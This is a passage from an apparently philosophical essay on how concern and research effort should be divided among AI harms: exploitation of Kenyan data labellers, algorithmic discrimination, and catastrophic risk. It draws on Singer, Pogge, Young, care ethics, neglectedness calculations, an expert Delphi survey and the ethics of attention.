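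Favouring one's own children passes this test. Parents usually care for children better than paid staff do, and attempts to suppress the preference tend to fail. In some early Israeli kibbutzim, which raised children communally, mothers sneaked into the nursery at night to kiss their sleeping children. Friendship passes because few people live happily without it, and gratitude passes because it rewards cooperation. Being neighbours matters mainly because it gives people chances to become friends and help each other, and Singer thinks cars and telephones have weakened that reason.

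Fellow citizens are the hardest category. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argues that people do better when each has one state responsible for them, just as hospital patients do better when each has one responsible doctor. Singer replies that this works only if every state has enough resources for the people assigned to it. When he was writing, $1,000 was three times the average annual income in some countries but would barely have supported an American family for a month, so helping abroad was more efficient.

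Christopher Wellman argues that inequality among people who share a society does special damage, because it can undermine their political equality and allow some to oppress others. Singer gives this some weight but thinks extreme poverty anywhere is more urgent. Wellman's argument applies quite well to discrimination by AI systems. Software that makes police or lenders treat one group as less trustworthy also lowers its members' standing in their own society, a harm that a count of lost loans would leave out.

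People may also have a special responsibility for what their own state does. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that citizens of a state owe one another special duties of justice because the state coerces them in their own name. Detroit's police act on behalf of Detroit's residents, who pay for them and can vote on how the city is run. A resident therefore owes Robert Williams something that a Londoner does not, and would still owe it while in Manila. This gives Americans a better reason than nearness to prioritize wrongful arrests in America. But it is a poor reason to ignore harms in Nairobi, because American law also determines what American companies must find out about their foreign contractors.

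Sidgwick's list includes people who have done us services, a category that data workers fit unexpectedly well. A labeller who reads descriptions of abuse so that a chatbot won't repeat them has done a service to everyone who uses it. Wages normally settle that debt. Whether less than $2 an hour settles it is a question about fair exchange, and the labeller's nationality doesn't help to answer it.

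### Failing to help and doing harm

Singer and Kamm disagree about how much we must do to help strangers, but there is far less disagreement about harming them. Kamm notes that people do not think the duty not to harm strangers is stronger towards those nearby, and Hartford regards the duty not to harm or exploit distant people as much less controversial than the duty to assist them. A factory owner who poisons a river can't defend himself by saying that the people downstream live far away. If AI companies harm their data workers, the workers' complaint doesn't depend on whether Singer or Kamm is right about helping strangers.

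The harder step is to show that buying labelled data harms anyone. The Kenyan labellers accepted the work, and they needed the money and objected when Sama ended it. A company can argue that they were better off than they would have been without the job. But a deal can benefit people and still exploit them. A man who sells water to someone dying of thirst for everything she owns has saved her life and taken advantage of her. Psychological injury from the work is also a harm in the ordinary sense, and wages don't fully excuse an employer who could have prevented it cheaply.

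These arguments apply to the companies that set the terms. Thomas Pogge and Iris Marion Young wanted to explain why people much further from the decision, including ordinary consumers, might also be responsible.

### Pogge on imposing unjust rules

In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries are wrong to see themselves as bystanders to poverty abroad. Their governments largely write the rules of trade, patents and finance. Those rules also let whoever seizes power in a country sell its natural resources and borrow money in its name, which rewards coups and leaves the population with the debts. If these rules foreseeably keep people in severe poverty, and workable alternatives would not, those who impose the rules are harming the poor. Pogge thinks people who take part in this harm and profit from it must work to reform the rules or make up for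 the damage. His argument relies only on the duty not to harm, so it can appeal to someone who finds Singer's principle too demanding.

Mathias Risse objects that the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen greatly over the past two centuries, which is hard to explain if the global order is harmful. Pogge thinks this progress does not answer his charge, because he compares the present order with feasible alternatives rather than with the past. Similarly, an employer who halves the number of accidents at his factory is still responsible for those he could easily have prevented. Others say that poor countries differ so much in their success that their own governments must be the main cause of their poverty. Pogge replies that pupils in the same class also get very different marks, but this does not show that the quality of the teaching makes no difference.

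Pogge's argument extends fairly easily to data work, though he wasn't writing about AI. Kenyan graduates accept a job reading about child abuse partly because they have few better options. If international rules help to keep their options poor, companies that can hire cheaply as a result are profiting from an injustice, and so, to a smaller degree, are the people who use their products. Those users would owe the workers some compensation or support for reform. The argument is weakest on how much they owe, because nobody can say with any confidence how much of the poverty in Nairobi comes from international rules.

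### Young on taking part in unjust structures

Young developed her account with clothing factories as the main example and stated it most fully in the posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, which courts use, we look for the person whose action caused the harm and then blame, fine or punish them. This model suits the Kenyan lawsuits against Meta and its contractors, but it works badly for what she calls structural injustice, in which many people follow accepted rules for ordinary reasons and the combined result leaves others exposed to deprivation or domination. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt has done nothing a court would recognise as the cause of a seamstress's 14-hour day.

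Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, whatever country they live in. This responsibility concerns what people do from now on, not guilt, and they can meet it only by acting with others. Since nobody can work on every injustice, Young suggests considering how much power one has over a process, how much one gains from it, how strong an interest one has in changing it, and whether one belongs to a group that could act.

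A few large buyers hold most of the power in data work and could write a minimum wage and access to counselling into their contracts. Engineers and users gain from the labelling and can afford to pay more for it. The workers have the strongest interest in change, and Young counts victims among those responsible, which sounds harsh but gives outsiders a reason to work with the moderators' unions instead of speaking for them. Universities have a collective ability that individual academics lack, since they buy software in bulk. Students used similar leverage in the campaigns against sweatshops by pressing their universities to check who made the clothing that carried the university's name. A research conference could likewise ask how much the people who labelled a new dataset were paid.

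In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objects to Young's separation of responsibility from blame. If a person has a responsibility to act and ignores it for years, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to blame her. The objection seems right, at least for companies. An AI company that first read about its labellers' conditions in January 2023 has had more than three years to look into them.

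Young also leaves people much discretion over how to meet their responsibility. Her claim is easier to establish than Pogge's because it requires only that a person take part in the process, not that she harm anyone. But someone who signs one petition about data work could believe she had done her share, and the social connection model offers little basis for disagreeing with her.

### Care ethics and the people nearby

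Care ethics starts from particular relationships, so it is an unlikely source of duties to people one will never meet. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings described care as a relation in which one person gives another her full attention, lets his needs guide what she does, and sees him respond. She concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete such a relation with them without abandoning people who already depended on her.

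Critics objected that this view favours whoever happens to be close by. It may especially suit the rich, who mostly know other rich people. An AI researcher who followed it could devote herself to her students, colleagues and family and never have a reason to think about the workers who label data.

Noddings later gave more importance to "caring about", a concern for people beyond our reach that can lead us to support arrangements that let someone nearby care for them. For data work, this would mean paying for counsellors in Nairobi and making sure workers have time to see them.

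Joan Tronto's reply in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) goes further by treating care as a political matter as well as a personal one. She divides care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and finding out how the recipient responds. The first phase requires attentiveness, and Tronto thinks that failing to notice a need can itself be a moral failure. On this view, a company that never asks what its contractor's workers earn would be at fault even if nobody had told it of a problem. She also describes the "privileged irresponsibility" of people who can ignore certain needs because others, usually on low pay, meet those needs for them. Content moderators, for example, look at abuse so that other people don't have to, and most users never think about them.

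Tronto's last phase also supports a more exact criticism of how Sama ended its work for OpenAI. An employer who took the labellers' objections seriously would have looked for a way to reduce the harm without cutting pay.

Virginia Held argues in *The Ethics of Care* (2006) that care can also guide politics and relations between countries. She accepts that our ties to most people are weak but thinks they can still support some concern for them. However, as institutions extend care to millions of people, it becomes more like ordinary justice and loses the close attention to one person that made it distinctive. Care ethics is still useful for finding out what a particular group of workers needs, but it helps much less in deciding whether an organisation with one budget should spend it on 500 traumatised moderators or 5,000 borrowers unfairly rejected by a lender's software.

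### What the positions imply for the three AI harms

The table shows what each position would require of people outside the affected group, such as a researcher or citizen in California, and of the companies involved.

| Position | Data work | Discrimination at home | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Distance is no excuse; the duty depends on what a person can achieve and at what cost | Counts the same as an equal harm abroad | Counts in full wherever the victims live, adjusted for its probability |
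| Kamm | Stronger duty for people whose means of helping are near the workers | Stronger duty for people near the victims | Stronger duty for people near the source of the danger |
| Shared citizenship | Mainly a duty for Kenyans, but foreigners answer for their own states' laws on companies | Strong duty, especially where public bodies use the system | Each state protects its own citizens first |
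| Pogge | Those who profit owe reform or compensation | Applies where citizens uphold unjust rules | Developers and governments must not impose serious danger on others |
| Young | Everyone in the supply chain shares responsibility | Developers, buyers and users of the system share responsibility | Fits poorly, since the theory starts from existing injustice |
| Care ethics | Notice the workers and ask what they need | Look at the particular person whom the system has judged | Hard to apply without a particular person to respond to |

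Singer's principle removes distance as a reason to neglect data workers, but it gives them no special claim. A donor who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible might find that malaria nets do more good than anything she could do for moderators. The case for giving data workers priority comes mainly from Pogge and Young, and it depends on the workers' connection with the people who buy and use AI. On Young's view, a Californian who never uses AI and has no investments in it would owe data workers in Nairobi much less than an engineer at OpenAI would, although both live equally far away.

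Catastrophic risk looks different when treated as a harm rather than as a failure to help. A foundation that declines to fund safety research is failing to help, whereas a company that builds a system with a real chance of killing people everywhere is exposing a family in Nairobi to danger without its consent, mostly for the benefit of people elsewhere. Because the duty not to harm does not weaken with distance, the family can object as strongly as the company's neighbours can. The objection depends on the danger being real, so someone who thinks the probability is close to zero can accept the moral reasoning and still see nothing to object to.

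## How attention ought to be divided among harms

A foundation that gives every victim equal weight, wherever they live, still has to choose whom to help because its budget is limited. Money spent on therapy in Nairobi cannot also pay for lawyers in Detroit or research on how future AI systems might escape control. The foundation could use any of several standards to decide, and they lead to different choices.

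### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare problems by three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives, and it matters because one extra person is a 50% increase for a team of two but a 1% increase for a team of 100.

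A common way to combine the three factors into one number is to assume that every doubling of the workforce achieves the same amount, so that going from two workers to four helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Progress then grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, and one more worker is worth roughly importance × tractability ÷ the number of existing workers. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt defended this assumption in 2014 for research problems of unknown difficulty. If a solution is as likely to take between 10 and 20 years of work as between 100 and 200, each doubling of effort has the same chance of reaching it.

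In an invented example, two harms each have a tractability of 1. The first has a size of 100 and 100 people working on it, so another worker is worth 100 ÷ 100 = 1. The second has a size of 20 and two people working on it, so another worker is worth 20 ÷ 2 = 10. The next worker should therefore choose the smaller harm, and the larger one becomes the better choice only if it is more than ten times as tractable.

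Each person who starts working on the smaller harm makes the next one less valuable there, so not everyone should move to it. Once it has 20 people, an additional person would be equally valuable on either harm. If a planner could place all 102 people from scratch, the best split would be 85 on the larger harm and 17 on the smaller, because a harm five times as large should get five times as many people if the two are equally tractable.

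Small changes to the inputs can reverse the ranking:

| Change to the invented figures | Value of one more worker, first harm | Value of one more worker, second harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| The first harm is 12 times as tractable | 12 | 10 |
| The second harm has 40 workers once labour lawyers and trade unionists count | 1 | 0.5 |
| The second harm has a size of 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

How much effort already goes into improving conditions for data workers depends on whether general work on labour rights counts. The importance of catastrophic risk depends on a probability that experts dispute and on how much weight future generations get. Tractability is the hardest to estimate. A company can work out what it would cost to pay labellers more, but nobody knows how much of the danger from misaligned systems another thousand interpretability researchers would remove.

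Comparing two harms takes six such estimates. If each were typically wrong by a factor of three, in either direction and independently of the others, the ratio between the two harms would typically be wrong by a factor of about 15. A harm with a tenfold lead would then be the right choice only about four times in five, which is much better than guessing but a poor reason to abandon the other harm.

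The method is most useful when one harm is far more neglected than another. The main AI conferences publish about 31 papers on fairness and discrimination for every one on labour and data work. If papers are a fair proxy for effort, another study of labour is the better choice unless importance and tractability combined are more than 31 times greater for fairness, which few people would claim. The same reasoning favours work on scheming and dangerous capabilities, which have even fewer papers, though conference papers are a worse proxy for effort there.

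Logarithmic returns are also only an assumption. The formula gives an infinite value to the first worker on a problem that nobody studies, which cannot be right. Some work achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. A lawsuit for injured moderators needs a lawyer, a doctor and people who can find the claimants, and two of the three may accomplish very little. A problem can also be neglected because capable people tried it and gave up, and then the small workforce is evidence that the problem is hard.

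### What 272 experts ranked highest

When importance is hard to estimate, one option is to ask many people who know the subject and let them correct one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The first round took place in September 2025 and the next two in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

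The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards for AI, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

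The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity on a scale from 1 to 5 when nobody adds safeguards.

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
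| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within the five means little, because the scores differ by at most 0.05 and the intervals overlap. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. With new safeguards, three of the risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, and no risk fell below 5%. So the experts did not think that only rogue AI or weapons could cause a catastrophe.

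In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked the three that worried them most. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose concentration of power, and 22.1% chose large-scale disinformation and surveillance. Even the top risk got only about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' worries but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain some of this mismatch, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale did not capture.

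The experts disagreed most about how likely the very worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Some thought AI agents might be able to sustain attacks on vital infrastructure by 2030. Others replied that current systems have no goals of their own. According to Saeri and colleagues, disagreement about who is vulnerable is mostly factual, so better evidence could settle it, while disagreement about who is responsible mostly reflects different values.

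The experts' probabilities are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk tend to worry about it, and each expert rated only the risks in their own specialities. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in the opacity of AI systems, so differences between the ratings of two risks partly reflect differences between the people who rated them. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but their definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths.

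The definition of catastrophe also covers events of very different severity, because it counted both a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to more than $10 trillion, which is more than 100 times the financial loss. A 12% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean mostly a chance of expensive fraud for one risk and mostly a chance of mass death for another.

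Data workers hardly appear in the study. None of the 24 risks is about them, though one mentions "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers", and none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covers psychological injury. The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of participant are. They placed "affected stakeholders" among the two most vulnerable, but that group means people affected by an AI system's decisions or outputs, which leaves out people hurt while helping to make the system. A contractor that supplies labelled data fits best among the infrastructure providers, which the experts rated least vulnerable. They were probably thinking of cloud companies, so this rating isn't a considered judgement about labellers.

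Saeri and colleagues could report a region for 211 experts, including 91 from North America, 76 from Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. A panel with more African experts might have rated the same 24 risks differently, but the bigger problem is that the list came from existing catalogues of AI risk, so the experts could not rate a harm that earlier researchers had overlooked.

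Even a perfect ranking of severity would supply only one of the three factors. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts how much effort each risk already gets or how far more effort would reduce it. The fall in a risk's estimated probability when safeguards are added may be a poor measure of tractability. Competition between developers had one of the largest falls, about ten points, but Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting probability has further to fall. They also left the safeguards vague enough for each expert to imagine different ones.

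### The worst off and the wronged

Adding up harms can justify neglecting a small number of people who suffer badly. Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* is the best-known statement of another view, that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is.

Suppose wellbeing runs from 0 to 100 and its moral value is proportional to its square root. Treatment that lifts a traumatised moderator from 16 to 25 raises the square root from 4 to 5. A fair loan that lifts a borrower from 64 to 81 raises it from 8 to 9. The two benefits count equally, although the borrower gained 17 points and the moderator only 9. A curve that flattened faster as wellbeing rose would favour the moderator, and we cannot determine by experiment which curve is right.

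Giving some priority to worse-off people fits within the three-factor method, since it only changes how to calculate importance. A stricter version would always help the worst-off person first, however small the benefit and however many others lose out. That seems too strict, because it could require a funder to spend its whole budget on slightly easing one person's incurable pain when the same money could cure thousands of people who are nearly as badly off.

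Giving priority to the worst off only partly supports focusing on data workers. The Kenyan labellers' base salary and bonus came to about $240 a month, or $8 a day, whereas the World Bank's current threshold for extreme poverty is $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Many labellers support relatives, and some were seriously injured, so they have a strong claim compared with most people harmed by AI. But a donor who wanted to help the worst off anywhere would probably give to causes unrelated to AI. The standard also does not clearly count against work on catastrophic risk, because a disaster that reached every country would kill the poorest people too.

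Victims of injustice may have a claim to attention that does not depend on how badly off they are. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit would come far down a worldwide ranking of suffering, but the police wronged him, and many people think this gives his case priority over an equally unpleasant accident.

That priority is more convincing for redress than for rescue. If a careless driver has injured one person and a landslide has injured another just as badly, an ambulance crew shouldn't ask which of them suffered an injustice. Afterwards, only the person hit by the driver has someone to demand compensation from. Injustice therefore matters more when deciding what AI companies, police forces and lenders owe the people they have harmed than when deciding what an uninvolved donor should fund.

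Research can still help victims of injustice in a way that totals of harm don't measure. A borrower turned down by a biased model can't demand redress until someone finds the pattern, and an audit that finds it gives thousands of people grounds for a complaint.

### Sharing out the work

Nobody has to work on every harm. The *Study Guide* to Singer's essay on famine points out that saving one drowning child is a rare and limited task, whereas the needs of the world's poor are more like an endless line of ponds with a child drowning in each. It suggests that someone in that position could sometimes take a break, even if a child drowned as a result, though it would still expect people to do far more than almost any of us do now. The comparison also fits AI harms fairly well. A person may reasonably specialise, provided that the field as a whole doesn't neglect some harms.

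Individual choices do not guarantee a good division of attention. Suppose that half of 100 researchers think discrimination is the most important harm, the other half think catastrophic risk is, and all of them rank data work second. If everyone works on their first choice, discrimination and catastrophic risk get 50 people each and data work gets none, although nobody considers it unimportant. This is one reason to ask experts for their top three worries, as Saeri and colleagues did, rather than only their first.

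Workers can also overcorrect. If all 102 in the earlier example moved to the smaller harm because it was a ten times better choice, nobody would be left working on the larger one. A ranking of harms applies only to the next person choosing, given where everyone else is working, and it becomes outdated as people follow it.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a related point about science in 1990. If every scientist pursues the theory that currently looks most promising, nobody will be working on an alternative if it fails. A community can therefore do better when some of its members pursue a less likely theory, even if they do so because they want a prize to themselves. The same is true of harms whose probability is disputed. A field in which some people expect loss of control and others consider it fanciful will probably prepare better for both possibilities than one in which everyone adopts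 the majority view.

Skills are another reason to specialise. A machine-learning engineer might be 20 times as productive at interpretability as at interviewing moderators. On the invented figures, this outweighs a tenfold advantage in neglectedness, so she should stay in interpretability. A labour sociologist choosing between the two harms should work on the harm to moderators. A funder has more freedom than either, because it can hire people with whichever skills are missing.

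When different groups divide the work on AI harms, someone needs to check for harms that none of them covers. Technical researchers can assume that social scientists cover data work, while social scientists assume that labour organisations do, and the labour organisations may have no staff who understand the industry. A funder could keep part of its budget, say a tenth, for harms that its advisers consider serious but that none of them works on. The exact share would be arbitrary, but without one, whether these harms get funded would be left to chance.

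### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who rank harms differently can sometimes still support the same rules. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do and leave aside why. They recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in which states with very different philosophies endorsed one list of rights.

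They suggest four areas in which researchers worried about present systems and researchers worried about future ones could cooperate:

- **Publishing research that others could misuse.** One group may fear fraud and abuse of vulnerable people, and the other may fear the open development of very powerful systems.
- **Military uses of AI.** The two groups had already campaigned together on this.
- **Disinformation.** Both need a public that can tell what is true.
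- **Surveillance and manipulation.** One group objects to the loss of privacy now, and the other fears that a future regime could use such tools to fix its values in place indefinitely.

Data work is not on the list. Agreements of this kind tend to favour harms that worry both groups, so a harm that neither group prioritises is likely to be left out again. It could still be included through a measure that serves another purpose, such as a law requiring AI developers to record which firms labelled their training data, where, and on what terms. Security specialists would want this record because tampering with labels can corrupt a model, and unions would want it because it would show them whom to ask about pay.

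Stix and Maas use three episodes from the history of technology to argue for cooperation. Quarrels among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s turned into a public dispute between two stereotypes. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But three selected cases can't show that united fields usually have more influence, because a field might be united for the same reasons that made its proposal easy to accept. The missile treaty also lasted only until the United States withdrew in 2002.

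Stix and Maas acknowledge drawbacks to agreeing on a policy without discussing the reasons for it. The parties may not know when their agreement will break down, and an early compromise can cut short an argument that would have led everyone to a better policy. Worst of all, they may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the dispute. Stix and Maas recommend tying agreements to specific measures, such as certification after named safety tests.

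Agreement without shared reasons works better for rules than for budgets, because people who back the same law can still want to divide the same money differently. It can widen the set of measures that nobody opposes, but it can't determine how much money each harm should get.

### Whether attention itself can be wrong

In rankings and agreements, attention counts as a resource that does good or is wasted. Some philosophers argue that a person's pattern of attention can also be wrong in itself, much as a belief can be unjustified.

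Watzl's *The Ethics of Attention* models its subject on an older debate about the ethics of belief, which began with an 1877 essay by William Clifford. Watzl argues that attention explains at least as much about a person's mind and behaviour as belief does, so it deserves at least as much moral scrutiny. On his account, to attend is to give some parts of one's mental life priority over others. A rule about attention is therefore about how to set those priorities, for example that someone ought to give one thing more attention than another.

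His clearest example is a manager with an unconscious prejudice who reads job applications. She notices the weak parts of an outsider's CV and the strong parts of an insider's. These weaknesses and strengths are real, so she need not believe anything false about either applicant, but she still judges them unfairly. In another example, a person knows that a friend has helped her but never thinks about it, so she lacks gratitude even though her belief is correct.

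In 2023 the philosopher Jessie Munton applied a similar idea to prejudice. She argued that some prejudice consists entirely in which information comes to mind most easily. Someone might know only true facts about a minority, but if he always recalls facts about crime first, his knowledge of the group is organised unfairly. Munton thinks a computer system could be prejudiced in the same way, since the prejudice lies in how it arranges information.

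In her doctoral thesis, *Salience Perspectives*, Ella Whiteley imagines two newspaper articles that give the same information under different headlines. She argues that a change in what stands out can matter morally even when the content stays the same. The report of the Delphi study illustrates this. Its summary led with the probabilities of catastrophe. If it had led with the experts' view that the public is most exposed and least able to prevent harm, readers would have come away with a different idea of what the experts thought most pressing.

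Whiteley (2022), in *Harmful salience perspectives*, argues that too much attention can also do harm. She suggests that some women who have been raped may decide against testifying because they do not want the rape to become what others notice and remember most about them. Even if the people who dwell on this true fact are sympathetic, Whiteley argues, they can still harm a woman by attending mainly to parts of her identity that don't reflect her agency, reasoning or personality.

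Reports about data workers in Nairobi are mostly about trauma, for good reason, but workers there have also organised a union and gone to court. A campaign that presents them only as damaged people may raise money but also make it harder for them to be heard as negotiators. Data workers need a larger share of attention, and some of it should go to their demands.

Many people object that nobody can choose what catches their attention. Watzl replies that we judge emotions fitting or unfitting without supposing that people choose them, and that philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible only for what they control. People can also control their attention indirectly. A manager who knows that she skims outsiders' CVs can use a checklist, and an editor who notices that every story comes from one country can assign a reporter to another.

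It is harder to show that dividing attention unfairly is wrong apart from its results. Reading CVs unfairly seems objectionable mainly because good candidates lose jobs. If the habit never changed a decision, some people would still call it a fault and others would not. For most AI harms this dispute makes little practical difference, since ignoring victims who could have been helped is bad on either view. It matters more for people whom nobody can help any longer, such as workers who have died, whom we might still owe some remembrance.

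### Salience and blame

Like Hartford, Richard Chappell and Helen Yetter-Chappell think it is more blameworthy to ignore a drowning child in front of us than one far away. They argued in 2016 that this is because the nearby child is more salient, which activates whatever concern for others we have. The *Study Guide* adopts their explanation and adds that we have just as strong a reason to save a distant child as a nearby one.

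The *Study Guide* tries to separate distance from salience by imagining that the pond is in another country and that you could save the child by pressing a button, at some sacrifice to yourself. It concludes that you would have to press it. That seems right, though a button wired to one particular child makes her need nearly as vivid as if she were nearby. An appeal to help content moderators doesn't link the reader's response to one particular person in this way, so most readers can leave it unanswered without showing themselves to be callous.

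If this is correct, blame is a poor guide to how attention ought to be divided. A researcher who wanted only to avoid looking heartless would work on whatever her colleagues found most shocking. Salience can help people notice a reason they already had, but it doesn't make the reason stronger. Someone who lets the distant child die should take the difference between the two children as a reason to worry about what she isn't noticing.

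### Whether a field can attend wrongly

Rules about attention can apply to a research field, even though a field has no mind and can't notice or overlook things as a person does. Watzl distinguishes rules about how the mind is organised from rules about which things in the world get more attention. The second kind needs only an ordering of those things, and a field has one in its papers, posts and grants. He also observes that the public already argues about collective attention, for example when people object that statues and paintings draw attention to generals and not to the enslaved people shown beside them.

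Attention can be divided wrongly among harms even if no contributor has done anything wrong. Each researcher who used American data in a fairness paper may have had a good reason, such as a tight deadline or a dataset that reviewers trusted, yet together the papers leave out most of the world. It would be a mistake to blame any one of those researchers for the overall pattern, but it is reasonable to blame people who have some control over it, such as heads of foundations, conference organisers and editors of the lists of risks that others copy.

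Some harms are larger or easier to reduce than others, so unequal attention does not prove that a field has its priorities wrong. A better test is to change only the victim, as in the suggested experiment with project proposals about workers in Ohio or Kenya. If researchers rated the Ohio version more highly, the field would be responding to something other than the harm. Another test is whether attention changes when new evidence appears. The Kenyan labellers' pay became public in 2023, yet two years later outside evaluators had still hardly examined data labour. Company secrecy only partly excuses this, because *TIME* had already shown that outsiders can learn a great deal from workers and their payslips.
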